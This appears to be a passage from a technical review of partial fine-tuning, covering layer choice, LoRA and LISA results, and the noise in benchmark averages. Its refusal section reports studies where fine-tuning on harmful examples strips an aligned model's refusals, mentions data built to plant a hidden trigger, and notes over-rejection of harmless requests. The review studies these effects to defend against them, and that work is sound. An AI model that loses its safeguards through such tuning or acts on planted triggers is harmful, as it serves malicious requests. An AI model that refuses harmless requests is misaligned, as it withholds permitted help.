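Here $r_l$ is the LoRA rank in layer $l$, and $g_l$ is the total size of the gradients that one unit of rank receives there. At a matched budget, the ranks add up to the same number in each condition, but the condition that puts more of its rank in layers with large gradients learns faster at the start.

Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. In exploratory runs with LoRA in every layer, Qwen's gradients were largest between 50 and 64 percent of the depth, inside its best window. Llama's gradients were large from the lower layers to the middle and dropped after about two-thirds of the depth. Its best window was also lower than Qwen's.

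Gradient size is one of the ways layers at different depths differ, so depth is still relevant. But the matched-budget result may only mean that the middle learns faster, in which case a higher learning rate or a longer run might let the even spread catch up. Chen and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, when even the best condition in Qwen had lowered the loss only from 0.693 to 0.674. Their experiment shows which layers learn fastest in a short run at one learning rate, but not how they would compare after a long run.

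### Giving every layer the same step size

Researchers often observe that ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states most near the output, and this has long been a reason to train only the top layers. But the pattern could arise simply because those layers receive larger updates. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tests this by directly removing differences in step size between layers.

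Billa let AdamW calculate each step as usual, then rescaled the change in every layer:

$$\Delta W_l \;\leftarrow\; \tau\,\frac{\|W_l\|}{\|\Delta W_l\|}\,\Delta W_l, \qquad \tau = 10^{-3}$$

Every layer then moves by a thousandth of its own weight norm at each step, and the gradient sets only the direction of the change. Billa compared the hidden states before and after training at seven depths, using 290 short texts, and fitted a straight line to the amount of change across depth. A positive slope means the change grows towards the output.

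With ordinary steps, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs. With equal steps, the result depended on the architecture. Most transformers, including Llama and Qwen, use sequential blocks, in which the feed-forward network takes as input the state after attention has added to it. In a parallel block, attention and the feed-forward network receive the same state, and the model adds both results. The table gives the slopes for training on ordinary next-token prediction.

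| Model | Block type | Ordinary steps | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium (345M) | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In the small models, across several training objectives, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks but was clearly positive in only 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, the parallel model instead had the steeper slope. So update size explains all of the pattern in some models and none of it in others, and a result from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

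A straight line can also hide how the change varies with depth. With equal steps, Pythia-160M's slope was zero even though its hidden states changed most around the middle. The measured change was 0.37 near the bottom, rose to 0.96 at 40 percent of the depth and fell to 0.48 at the output.

None of these measurements shows which layers are worth training. Even when every layer takes steps of the same size, changes in lower layers can accumulate and appear as a large change near the output. Billa also didn't test instruction tuning or preference tuning, and the largest model trained with equal steps had 1.4 billion parameters.

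A smaller experiment by Billa did test where to train. Billa put LoRA in the layers whose hidden states had changed most, in the same number of random layers, or in every layer at a lower rank, keeping the total number of parameters constant. The models were BERT and Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and each was trained on three objectives. Putting LoRA in every layer gave the lowest loss in five of the six cases and tied for the lowest in the other. When BERT was trained to predict masked words, the loss was 2.257 with LoRA in every layer, 2.305 with random layers and 2.440 with the layers that had changed most.

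This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that the even spread did worse than the middle third, because Billa's experiment didn't include the middle third. The layers that change most are mainly near the output, and the even spread also did better than the top window in Chen and colleagues' Llama experiment. Both studies indicate that the layers that change most under ordinary training aren't necessarily the best ones to train.

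### Training weights scattered at random

If the number of trainable parameters were the main limit, it should be possible to train a random selection of individual weights, regardless of layer. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), Xu and Zhang froze all but a small random fraction of a model's weights and matched LoRA on various tasks while training fewer parameters.

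The method needed an unusually high learning rate. Xu and Zhang's explanation is that freezing most weights makes the loss change more gradually as the remaining ones are trained, so those weights can and must move further to reach a good solution. Similarly, in Pan and colleagues' GSM8K tests, training fewer layers at a time required a higher rate. Anyone who had tried random weights only at LoRA's usual rate might have blamed the choice of weights for the poor results.

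The result is evidence that the tuned weights don't have to be carefully chosen. It doesn't show that depth is unimportant, because a random selection includes weights from every layer. To test depth, researchers would have to draw the same number of random weights separately from the bottom, middle and top of the network and find the best learning rate for each.

### Which views survive the controls

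The view that it is enough to train randomly chosen layers in turn holds up well against the learning-rate objection, because Pan and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method. It is weaker on layer position, because LISA has been compared with full tuning and with two fixed random layers, but not with random draws from the middle layers alone. Chen and colleagues found that windows of layers in different parts of a network can learn at very different speeds with the same number of parameters. Random draws may work because they keep reaching the more useful layers, not because all layers are equally useful.

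The best depth for those windows differed between Qwen and Llama, which gives some support to the view that each model has its own important set of layers. The evidence from ILA is less well controlled. Shi and colleagues compared their ranking with random choice by freezing the same number of modules, but modules differ in size. In LLaMA-2-7B, LoRA adds 1.8 times as many parameters to a feed-forward matrix as to an attention matrix at the same rank. If ILA tends to freeze attention matrices, it also leaves more parameters to train than random choice would. The MISA comparison avoids this problem by fixing the number of trainable parameters, and an informed choice still beat a random one by 2.5 points in mathematics.

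At a matched budget, the evidence is strongest for the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues used RL to compare single layers of equal size, and changing the learning rate didn't alter their ranking of the layers. Chen and colleagues found that training the middle layers gives a lower DPO loss than training evenly spaced layers. Neither result shows that training the middle layers gives better conversational answers, and Zhao and colleagues' SFT results don't settle the matter because their settings differ in the number of parameters.

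The evidence is weakest for the view that the top layers matter most. With equal numbers of parameters, the top layers did poorly in Zhu and colleagues' DPO runs, Chen and colleagues' window experiments and Zhang and colleagues' RL runs. How well the bottom layers do depends on the model and the method. In Llama-3.1-8B, both DPO studies found that the bottom layers learned more than the top layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small LoRA at the bottom learned almost nothing, but a whole new layer there matched full tuning.

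Searching over learning rates for each window and for the even spread would be the most useful test of how much of the middle's advantage comes from step size. It would also take little compute. Chen and colleagues' 77 training runs took about 22 GPU-hours in total, so repeating them all at five rates would take about 110, plus the work of generating and judging the answers.

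## Do equal scores mean equal behaviour?

Claims that tuning a few layers is enough rest mostly on benchmark averages, but two models with the same average can behave differently. If two models each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests, they can still disagree on as many as 20, because each could answer ten that the other refuses. Training measures aren't more reliable, since a lower DPO loss didn't reliably lead to better answers in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

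### How precise an MT-Bench average is

Many of the differences between partial and full tuning are only 0.1 to 0.3 points on MT-Bench. The benchmark has ten questions in each of eight categories, and each question has a follow-up, so an average score is calculated from 160 graded answers.

Pan and colleagues' repeated LISA runs give some indication of the noise. Each model's scores varied by at most 0.05, although their text gives the limit as 0.13. Each run produced new answers and new grades, so this spread includes some variation from the judge as well as from training. But every run used the same 80 questions, and a method that scores higher on those might not score higher on others.

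The category scores give a rough idea of how much the choice of questions matters. On LLaMA-2-7B, LISA's lead over full tuning ranges from 1.00 in writing to −0.20 in extracting information from a text. The eight leads have a standard deviation of 0.40, so their average has a standard error of about

$$\frac{0.40}{\sqrt{8}} = 0.14$$

The same calculation for all four models gives these results.

| Model | LISA's lead over full tuning | Standard error |
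|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.47 | 0.24 |

LISA's lead is more than two standard errors only on TinyLlama, and it is just short of that on LLaMA-2-70B. LISA led on all four models, which makes luck less likely, but the models all answered the same questions, so the four results are not fully independent. With as much variation as on LLaMA-2-7B, reliably detecting a lead of 0.1 would take about 640 questions.

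Shi and colleagues' gains from freezing the lowest-ranked modules were about as small. They were consistent enough that random variation between runs is unlikely to explain them, but they could still be specific to the questions in MT-Bench.

This imprecision also affects claims that two methods match. Training two fixed layers of LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.12 points below full tuning on average. If that gap is as uncertain as LISA's lead, the true gap could be as large as 0.4 points, and the recovered share would then be about 0.7 instead of about 0.9.

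### What the average hides in LLaMA-2-70B

LISA's largest lead over full tuning is on LLaMA-2-70B, where it trained four of the 80 layers at a time. The table gives the average MT-Bench scores over three runs.

| Category | Untuned | Full tuning | LISA | LISA's lead over full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 7.77 | 6.45 | 8.18 | +1.73 |
| Roleplay | 5.52 | 7.50 | 7.90 | +0.40 |
| Reasoning | 2.95 | 5.50 | 5.45 | −0.05 |
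| Code | 1.70 | 3.40 | 4.45 | +1.05 |
| Mathematics | 1.70 | 2.15 | 2.75 | +0.60 |
| Extraction | 6.40 | 7.55 | 7.45 | −0.10 |
| Science and technology | 7.42 | 8.10 | 8.60 | +0.50 |
| Humanities | 8.07 | 9.40 | 9.05 | −0.35 |
| Average | 5.19 | 6.25 | 6.72 | +0.47 |

Writing and code account for about three-quarters of LISA's lead over full tuning. In writing, full tuning lowered the model's score by 1.32 points, while LISA raised it by 0.41. Pan and colleagues call this decline an alignment tax, a loss of existing ability that comes with alignment tuning. LISA leads in writing mainly because it avoided this loss. The two methods score almost the same in reasoning and extraction.

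The smaller models have different profiles. On Mistral-7B, LISA led by 1.34 points in writing and 1.20 in science and technology but trailed by 0.80 in roleplay, and its overall lead was only 0.21. Each category has only ten questions, so a gap in one category on one model could be due to chance.

Pan and colleagues suggest that LISA mainly improves performance on tasks that depend on memory, such as writing and the humanities, and helps less with reasoning. They base this largely on comparisons with LoRA. The 70-billion-parameter results don't fit this pattern when LISA is compared with full tuning, since LISA scored higher in code and mathematics but lower in the humanities.

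LISA also did worse than full tuning on GSM8K, although it led in MT-Bench's mathematics category. The GSM8K scores come from models trained separately on GSM8K's own problems, not from the models in the table above.

| Test | Untuned | Full tuning | LISA | LISA's recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 5.19 | 6.25 | 6.72 | 1.44 |
| GSM8K | 54.8 | 67.1 | 61.1 | 0.51 |
| PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 83.0 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 1.10 |

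The six-point deficit on GSM8K is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For the same model, LISA recovered all of full tuning's gain on two tests and half of it on the third. The share of the gain that a method recovers in general instruction tuning doesn't predict how well it will work for arithmetic.

Pan and colleagues give only overall averages for the runs with two fixed layers, so it is unknown whether those runs improved the same categories as full tuning.

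### Follow-up questions

The new bottom layer that Zhu and colleagues trained with DPO matched full DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which use single prompts. MT-Bench also tests whether a model can continue a conversation. The table gives the scores for the opening question, then the follow-up. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers.

| Model | SFT model | Full DPO | New bottom layer |
|---|---|---|---|
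| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.39 / 5.53 | 6.98 / 6.51 | 7.11 / 6.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.99 / 6.43 | 7.66 / 7.28 | 7.46 / 7.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.85 / 5.30 | 7.49 / 6.68 | 7.51 / 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.43 / 7.01 | 8.21 / 7.80 | 8.21 / 6.70 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods tied on opening questions, but on follow-ups the adapter scored 1.10 points lower and fell 0.31 below the SFT model. Its recovered share of the gain was 1 on opening questions and −0.39 on follow-ups. On the other three models, the adapter trailed by only 0.09 to 0.15 points on follow-ups and recovered more than 0.8 of the gain.

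This decline is easy to miss. When Zhu and colleagues compare the adapter with LoRA and full tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, they list an MT-Bench score of 8.21 for both the adapter and full DPO, but that score covers only the opening questions. Averaged over both turns, the adapter scored 7.46 and full DPO 8.01. They also give a single MT-Bench score for each run in their comparison of the top and bottom layers, so those scores may leave out the follow-ups.

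In one example of this failure, the model first solved a logic puzzle about executives and their coloured cars. When then asked for the car colours in order from last to first, it listed popular car colours, starting with black, white and silver, instead of using the puzzle. It gave the right order when the researchers added "According to the above passage" to the request. The model could still use the earlier text, but did so only when the prompt pointed to it.

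Zhu and colleagues blame the decline on the preference data, which contain only single-turn conversations. But full DPO used the same data and raised the follow-up score from 7.01 to 7.80, so the decline must also depend on training only the adapter or on the settings used for it.

In one experiment, the researchers used the adapter for the opening answer and switched it off for the follow-up. The follow-up score rose from 6.70 to 7.61, so the problem came from using the adapter in the second turn, not from a poor first answer. In another, they tried 16 combinations of adapter strength in the two turns, and the follow-up scores varied between 7.18 and 7.71 without a clear pattern. Given that variation, the gap of 1.10 points looks real, while gaps of 0.09 to 0.15 could be noise.

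In the second experiment, the starting model went through the multi-turn SFT data once more before adapter training. The follow-up score was then 7.20 for the SFT model and 7.39 with the adapter, so the decline disappeared. The results are labelled Qwen2-7B rather than Qwen2.5-7B, and if the label is correct, the change of model may explain part of the difference. The result suggests that longer SFT can protect a partly tuned model's conversational ability, but it doesn't show that the adapter then matches full DPO, because there was no full-DPO run from the same starting point.

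### Retention of earlier knowledge

One argument for partial tuning is that frozen layers preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues tested this on OLMo2-13B by measuring perplexity on text from IFEval and MT-Bench. They took a perplexity close to the untuned model's as a sign that the tuned model had kept its knowledge.

| Layers with LoRA | IFEval text | MT-Bench text |
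|---|---|---|
| None | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| All | 14.70 | 13.76 |
| Bottom fifth | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| Two-fifths from the middle upwards (00110) | 14.54 | 13.60 |
| Top fifth | 14.65 | 13.72 |

Training the middle layers changed perplexity least, even though that setting trained twice as many layers as either end setting. Depth therefore seems to matter here. But the differences are tiny. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so the rise from 14.53 to 14.70 corresponds to an increase in loss of

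$$\ln\frac{14.70}{14.53} = 0.012$$

Applying LoRA to every layer made each token of the IFEval text about 1.2 percent less probable on average. Zhao and colleagues give no error bars for this figure.

The test also can't distinguish keeping knowledge from learning little. A model that learned nothing would have the same perplexity as the untuned model, which is the best possible result. Showing an advantage would require the same model to keep its perplexity low and do well on the new task. But the setting with the best GSM8K score for OLMo2-13B, 01110, wasn't tested for retention. IFEval and MT-Bench also consist of instructions and questions, so predicting their wording is only weak evidence of factual knowledge.

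Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning measure forgetting more directly. In Pan and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-2-7B, full tuning hardly changed the MMLU score. It raised the score by 1.3 points on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, and by 1.0 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. By these measures, full tuning caused hardly any forgetting that LISA could have prevented.

Partial tuning can damage existing abilities. With Zhu and colleagues' adapter, Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score fell from 82.2 to 72.7, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 57.0 to 60.7. Qwen's drop is about six standard errors, although its Arena-Hard score was almost the same as with full DPO. They did not report GSM8K scores for full DPO, which may have caused a similar loss.

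### Refusing harmful requests

Researchers have studied refusals mainly in models that are already aligned. Tuning such a model for a new task may accidentally weaken its refusals, and freezing some layers might prevent this. The aim is to preserve an existing behaviour while the model learns something else.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), an early study of this approach, identified a small group of neighbouring layers in the middle of the network that helped the model distinguish malicious requests from normal ones. To find the group's boundaries, the researchers scaled the weights of candidate layers and observed how this affected over-rejection, the refusal of harmless requests. When they froze the group during further tuning, the model kept far more of its refusals than with full tuning and did about as well on the new task.

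*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary tuning disturbs the internal features behind refusal most in the middle-to-late layers. Some of the windows that did well in the DPO and SFT experiments include layers at this depth. Training only the middle layers could therefore weaken refusals, even if it preserves other abilities.

Another approach is to repair the model after tuning. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) propose SafeMERGE, which looks for layers that have moved away from safe behaviour and merges only those with the corresponding layers of a safety-aligned model. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct after tuning for mathematics or medical questions. It reduced harmful answers more than the other methods they tried, with little loss in task performance.

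The evidence for freezing weakened in 2026. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested it on six models from four families, using training data that contained harmful examples. When the data contained only a handful, as might happen by accident, freezing preserved some or most refusals in the four models tested with so few. With a hundred, refusals almost vanished in all six models even with freezing.

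Lee and colleagues also took the four models from the 2024 study and froze the layers it had identified. This preserved refusals no better than freezing the same number of other layers. Their test was harsher than the original, which had used ordinary instruction data and data designed to plant a hidden trigger. Freezing may still help a developer whose data are mostly clean, but the evidence for choosing those particular layers is weaker than it first appeared.

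The study also shows that a result can depend heavily on the measure. Lee and colleagues counted explicit refusals by searching for typical phrases, and separately used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, to check whether each answer was safe. After training on the hundred harmful examples, freezing made almost no difference to the number of explicit refusals, but it preserved some caution in a different form. The share of answers that contained no typical refusal phrase but that Llama-Guard still classified as safe rose from 7 to 30 percent, and two-thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

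### Behaviours that remain unmeasured

The refusal studies measure what later tuning destroys in models that are already aligned. They don't show whether a pretrained model turned into an assistant by tuning only a few layers would refuse harmful requests as reliably as one tuned in every layer, or whether it would refuse more harmless requests by mistake. Zhu and colleagues' preference data reward harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but their benchmarks don't test refusals.

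Evidence on honesty is almost as limited. Zhu and colleagues tested their adapter on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score rose from 54.3 to 56.9 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.4 to 58.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. Without a score for full DPO, we can't tell whether the adapter reproduces full DPO's effect on honesty. None of these comparisons measures calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

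The closest evidence on instructions unlike those in the training data is an IFEval test by Chen and colleagues, which was inconclusive. IFEval covers only requests that can be checked, and their LoRA runs had changed the tested models very little.

Researchers could test for equal behaviour directly by giving a partly tuned model and a fully tuned one the same prompts and counting how often they make the same choice, such as whether to refuse. Two full-tuning runs with different random seeds would also disagree on some prompts, so their disagreement should be the baseline. If the partly tuned model disagrees with the fully tuned one no more often than two fully tuned models disagree with each other, that would be much better evidence of similar behaviour than equal average scores.

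## What partial tuning shows about where post-training effects lie

If a partly tuned model made the same choice as a fully tuned one on every prompt, training only the selected layers would be enough to produce the effect, at least with that budget, learning rate and dataset. But full tuning might still produce the effect elsewhere in the network, because training can often reach the same behaviour by changing different parts.

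### Two layers that can each do the job

An invented network with one number per layer makes the problem concrete. Each layer adds a multiple of its input to the running state, as in a transformer:

$$h = x + ax, \qquad y = h + bh = (1+a)(1+b)\,x$$

Both $a$ and $b$ start at zero, so the network outputs $x$. The training target is $2x$. Training only the lower layer gives $a = 1$, and training only the upper layer gives $b = 1$. Both trained networks output $2x$ for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

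If both layers train at the same learning rate, gradient descent moves them equally and stops at $a = b = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41.

| Test | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Train only this layer | $2x$ | $2x$ |
| Freeze this layer and train the other | $2x$ | $2x$ |
| Train both, then reset this layer | $1.41x$ | $1.41x$ |
| Size of the change when both train | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Tuning either layer alone is sufficient, so neither is necessary, but full tuning changes both, and the finished network depends on both. The optimiser determines how the change is split between them. If the lower layer had four times the learning rate of the upper one, full tuning would end at $a = 0.67$ and $b = 0.20$, although the network would still output $2x$.

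A single layer's failure to reproduce full tuning can also mislead. Suppose a short run can move each number by at most 0.5. Either layer alone then reaches only $1.5x$, while the two together can reach $2x$. The single layer fails because it gets too few steps, and a longer run or a higher learning rate would fix that. A layer with too few trainable parameters could fail similarly.

Now suppose the target also depends on another input, $z$, which only the lower layer can read and which that layer ignores at first. The upper layer can't learn the task alone, however long it trains, because $z$ never reaches it unless the lower layer changes too. You can't tell from a low score after partial tuning which of these problems caused it.

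Real models also have more than one sufficient or nearly sufficient set of layers. In the DPO experiments of Chen and colleagues, training only layers 0–10 of Llama-3.1-8B recovered 0.60 of full tuning's improvement in loss, and training only layers 11–21 recovered 0.79. These shares add up to 1.39, even though the two sets have no layers in common. Quite different layers also recovered much of the gain in both single-layer RL and LISA's fixed-layer control.

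### Freezing a third of the network during RL

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* tests whether particular layers are necessary by freezing them in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The paper divides the 28 layers of the model's language network into a bottom third (layers 0–9), a middle third (10–18) and a top third (19–27).

They started from a model that had already been through SFT and ran GRPO for 2,000 steps, freezing one third at a time and keeping the other settings the same. They then measured three abilities:

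- Vision is the share of questions that the model answers correctly with the image but not with a black image in its place.
- Vision-to-reasoning is the share of mathematical questions that it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of it.
- Reasoning is accuracy on mathematics problems without images.

The table gives these scores and the accuracy on three benchmarks of visual mathematics, in percent.

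| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| RL, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| RL, bottom third frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| RL, middle third frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| RL, top third frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

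With the top third of its layers frozen, the model kept the whole gain in reasoning and three-quarters of the gain in vision-to-reasoning. With the middle third frozen, it kept the whole gain in vision-to-reasoning and scored higher in reasoning than with nothing frozen. These scores don't support the researchers' conclusion that freezing the top third eliminates the gains from RL and that changes in the middle and top layers are necessary.

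The benchmarks offer little more support. Freezing the middle third removed the gain on MathVista, but that gain was only 1.6 points. On MathVision, ordinary RL lowered the score, so there was no gain to remove. On MathVerse, freezing any third left the model below its starting score, and freezing the bottom third, supposedly the least important, had the largest effect.

Each condition ran only once, and the tests were probably small. The three ability scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per test. A score of 34 would then have a standard error of almost five points, which is more than most of the differences between the frozen versions. The starting model also scores 26 in reasoning here but 78 elsewhere in the study, so the test conditions must have differed.

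The same researchers also copied layers from models that had been through RL into the corresponding SFT models, using three published training recipes. Copying the middle and top thirds together raised both reasoning and vision-to-reasoning scores by 1 to 5 points in all three. This is the most consistent evidence for their conclusion, but it shows only that those layers can produce some of the gain, not that they are necessary for it.

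In one recipe, ReVisual-R1, RL raised the reasoning score from 81 to 88. Copying only the bottom third of the layers raised it to 85, only the middle third to 86, and only the top third to 84. These three gains add up to 12 points, but the full gain was 7. In another recipe, copying only the bottom third raised the score from 60 to 79, while the complete RL model scored 62. These results are too erratic to attribute the gain to any one third.

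### Removing trained adapters

Chen and colleagues tested how much models depend, after training, on the LoRA updates in different parts of the network. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA trained in every layer, and switched off the LoRA matrices in one third of the network. In a second test, they kept the matrices in one third and switched off the rest. Keeping only the middle third preserved 76.5% of the improvement in DPO loss in Qwen and 64.5% in Llama.

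The table compares these results with those from training a similar block alone. Each figure is a share of the improvement from applying LoRA to every layer, calculated from the losses Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Third of the network | Trained alone | Kept after training all | Lost when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bottom | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| | Middle | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
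| | Top | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bottom | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| | Middle | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| | Top | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

In the rows for Qwen's bottom third and Llama's top third, the blocks differ by one layer between the tests. The figures for training alone average three runs, while the other two columns come from a single run and 300 preference pairs.

In five of the six rows, training a block alone achieved more than training all the blocks together and then keeping only that block's changes. A block's score when trained alone is therefore a poor estimate of how much it contributes during full tuning.

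The kept shares add up to 1.21 in Qwen and 1.27 in Llama, and the lost shares to 0.87 and 0.71. The blocks' contributions therefore overlap, so each adds less when the others are in place. The same happens in the invented network if the loss is the squared distance from the target. Keeping either layer's change preserves 0.66 of the improvement, and removing it loses 0.34. The kept shares sum to 1.31 and the lost shares to 0.69, although the two layers are exactly alike.

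Qwen has the clearest pattern, with the middle third leading in every column. But other positions can also work in Qwen, since Zhu and colleagues' new bottom layer matched full DPO on two benchmarks.

Removing LoRA from the middle third of Llama affected the loss most but had no clear effect on a judge's overall rating of the answers, which runs from 1 to 5. Removing it from the bottom third lowered the rating by 0.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.31 to 0.61. When Chen and colleagues removed LoRA from layers 9–19 instead of 11–21, the rating fell by 0.26, although the two windows share nine of their eleven layers.

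A fall in the rating may also reflect damage. With the bottom third switched off, the higher layers receive states unlike those in training, and their own changes may do harm. Separating lost improvement from new damage would require the untuned Llama's rating on the same prompts, which Chen and colleagues don't give. They warn that blocks trained together can interact, and they don't assign any block an exclusive function.

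### Where full tuning changes the weights

Comparing weights before and after full tuning shows its effects more directly. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for ten published models that developers had trained with RL or preference methods such as DPO. The paper counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than $10^{-5}$. By this measure, RL and preference training changed about 5 to 30 percent of the weights, while SFT changed 85 to 94 percent.

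The changed weights were spread across the layers. A similar fraction of weights changed in nearly every weight matrix of the DPO and RL models examined, and the only clear exceptions were the small normalisation parameters, which hardly changed. The changes also had nearly full rank, unlike LoRA's, which are confined to a few directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues infer that reproducing the fully tuned model's behaviour requires updating every layer, though only some of the weights in each. Zhang and colleagues found that training a single layer recovered most of the gain from full RL, which is evidence against that inference, at least for benchmark scores. The two sets of measurements are still compatible.

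When no layer is frozen, the gradient reaches every layer and the optimiser adjusts them all, even if changing one would have been enough. In the invented network, full tuning changes both numbers, although changing either would suffice. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the solution that training finds when nothing is frozen, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether another solution exists when all layers but one are frozen.

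Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. These models did slightly better than the originals, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 in mathematics after RL. Training these scattered weights is therefore also enough to match full tuning. It also led back to nearly the same weights as before, with 94 percent matching after DPO and 90.5 percent after RL. Training one layer probably wouldn't do this, because it can match a score but can't reproduce changes in the other layers.

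### How rounding affects the count

Few weights change partly because computers store them at low precision. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of RL, but about 99 percent are unchanged after the step when rounded to bfloat16.

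Rounding hides changes to a weight $w$ that are smaller than roughly $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. One step of Adam at a typical RL learning rate moves a weight by around 0.000003, so a visible change would take about 26 steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.0005 can change visibly in a single step. Changes too small to be visible accumulate in the high-precision copy of the weights that training keeps.

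This undermines the idea that training does not act on the other 70 to 95 percent of the weights. It may also help explain why separate runs change many of the same weights. Two of Mukherjee and colleagues' DPO runs with different random seeds had about 60 percent of their changed weights in common, against 37 percent expected by chance. If updates to small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily, those weights will tend to change in every run, whatever they do in the model. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite an experiment in which training entirely at higher precision removed the sparsity.

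*The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives rounding a smaller role. It argues that RL itself tends to change certain weights more than others, and that rounding only makes this pattern easier to see by hiding places where the changes are always tiny. In its measurements, the visible changes overlapped less than expected by chance with the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions. Both accounts could be partly right, but neither implies that the effect of RL lies in a few layers.

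Other comparisons suggest that even full tuning doesn't always change the weights in the same way. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the weight changes of two RL models layer by layer and concluded that RL models take different shortcuts through weight space, whereas SFT models converge on shared directions. This is consistent with the overlap between runs, because two runs can change many of the same weights but move them in different directions.

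Evenly spread weight changes can also have uneven effects on the hidden states. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B during GRPO training on a game and found that the states changed most around layer 12 of 28. There, a statistic for how clearly they separated the game's turns fell from 5,285 to 316, but in the trained model it was back up to 5,484 by layer 24. Later layers still represented the turn clearly, though someone who looked only at layer 12 might conclude that the model had lost track of it.

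### Finding a fact and editing it

Research on factual knowledge found the same gap between where something is and where it can be changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. A typical prompt asks for the city where the Space Needle stands.

To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. It adds noise to the subject of the prompt, which makes the model lose the answer, then restores the original output of a few neighbouring feed-forward networks. If the answer becomes likely again, those layers carry information about the fact. To edit a fact, they used ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest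 possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Layers with strong tracing results did not have high rewrite scores, although they should if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent.

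ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation behind the first of those figures must come from the last layer. The figure isn't evidence that ROME works only in a few special layers. The DPO results were similar, in that training worked in several places but poorly in the top layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to an earlier or later layer can override what the other layers contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also tried using four editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them and restore them from noisy input. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2 percent of the variation.

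Their experiment reverses the reasoning used with partial tuning. They located a fact in the model and then tested whether that was the best place to change it, whereas with partial tuning, researchers find layers where training works and may conclude that the effect must lie there. If knowing where something is stored doesn't show where best to change it, there is little reason to think that a successful change shows where the effect lies. However, single facts in short prompts are much simpler than an assistant's behaviour, and the link might be stronger for some kinds of post-training.

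### Whether a few trained layers make alignment superficial

Researchers also use small sets of trainable parameters as evidence about what post-training does. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format or style to use with people. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, describe three arguments for it: a few examples can be enough to adapt a model, so can a few trainable parameters, and sometimes a good prompt works without any training.

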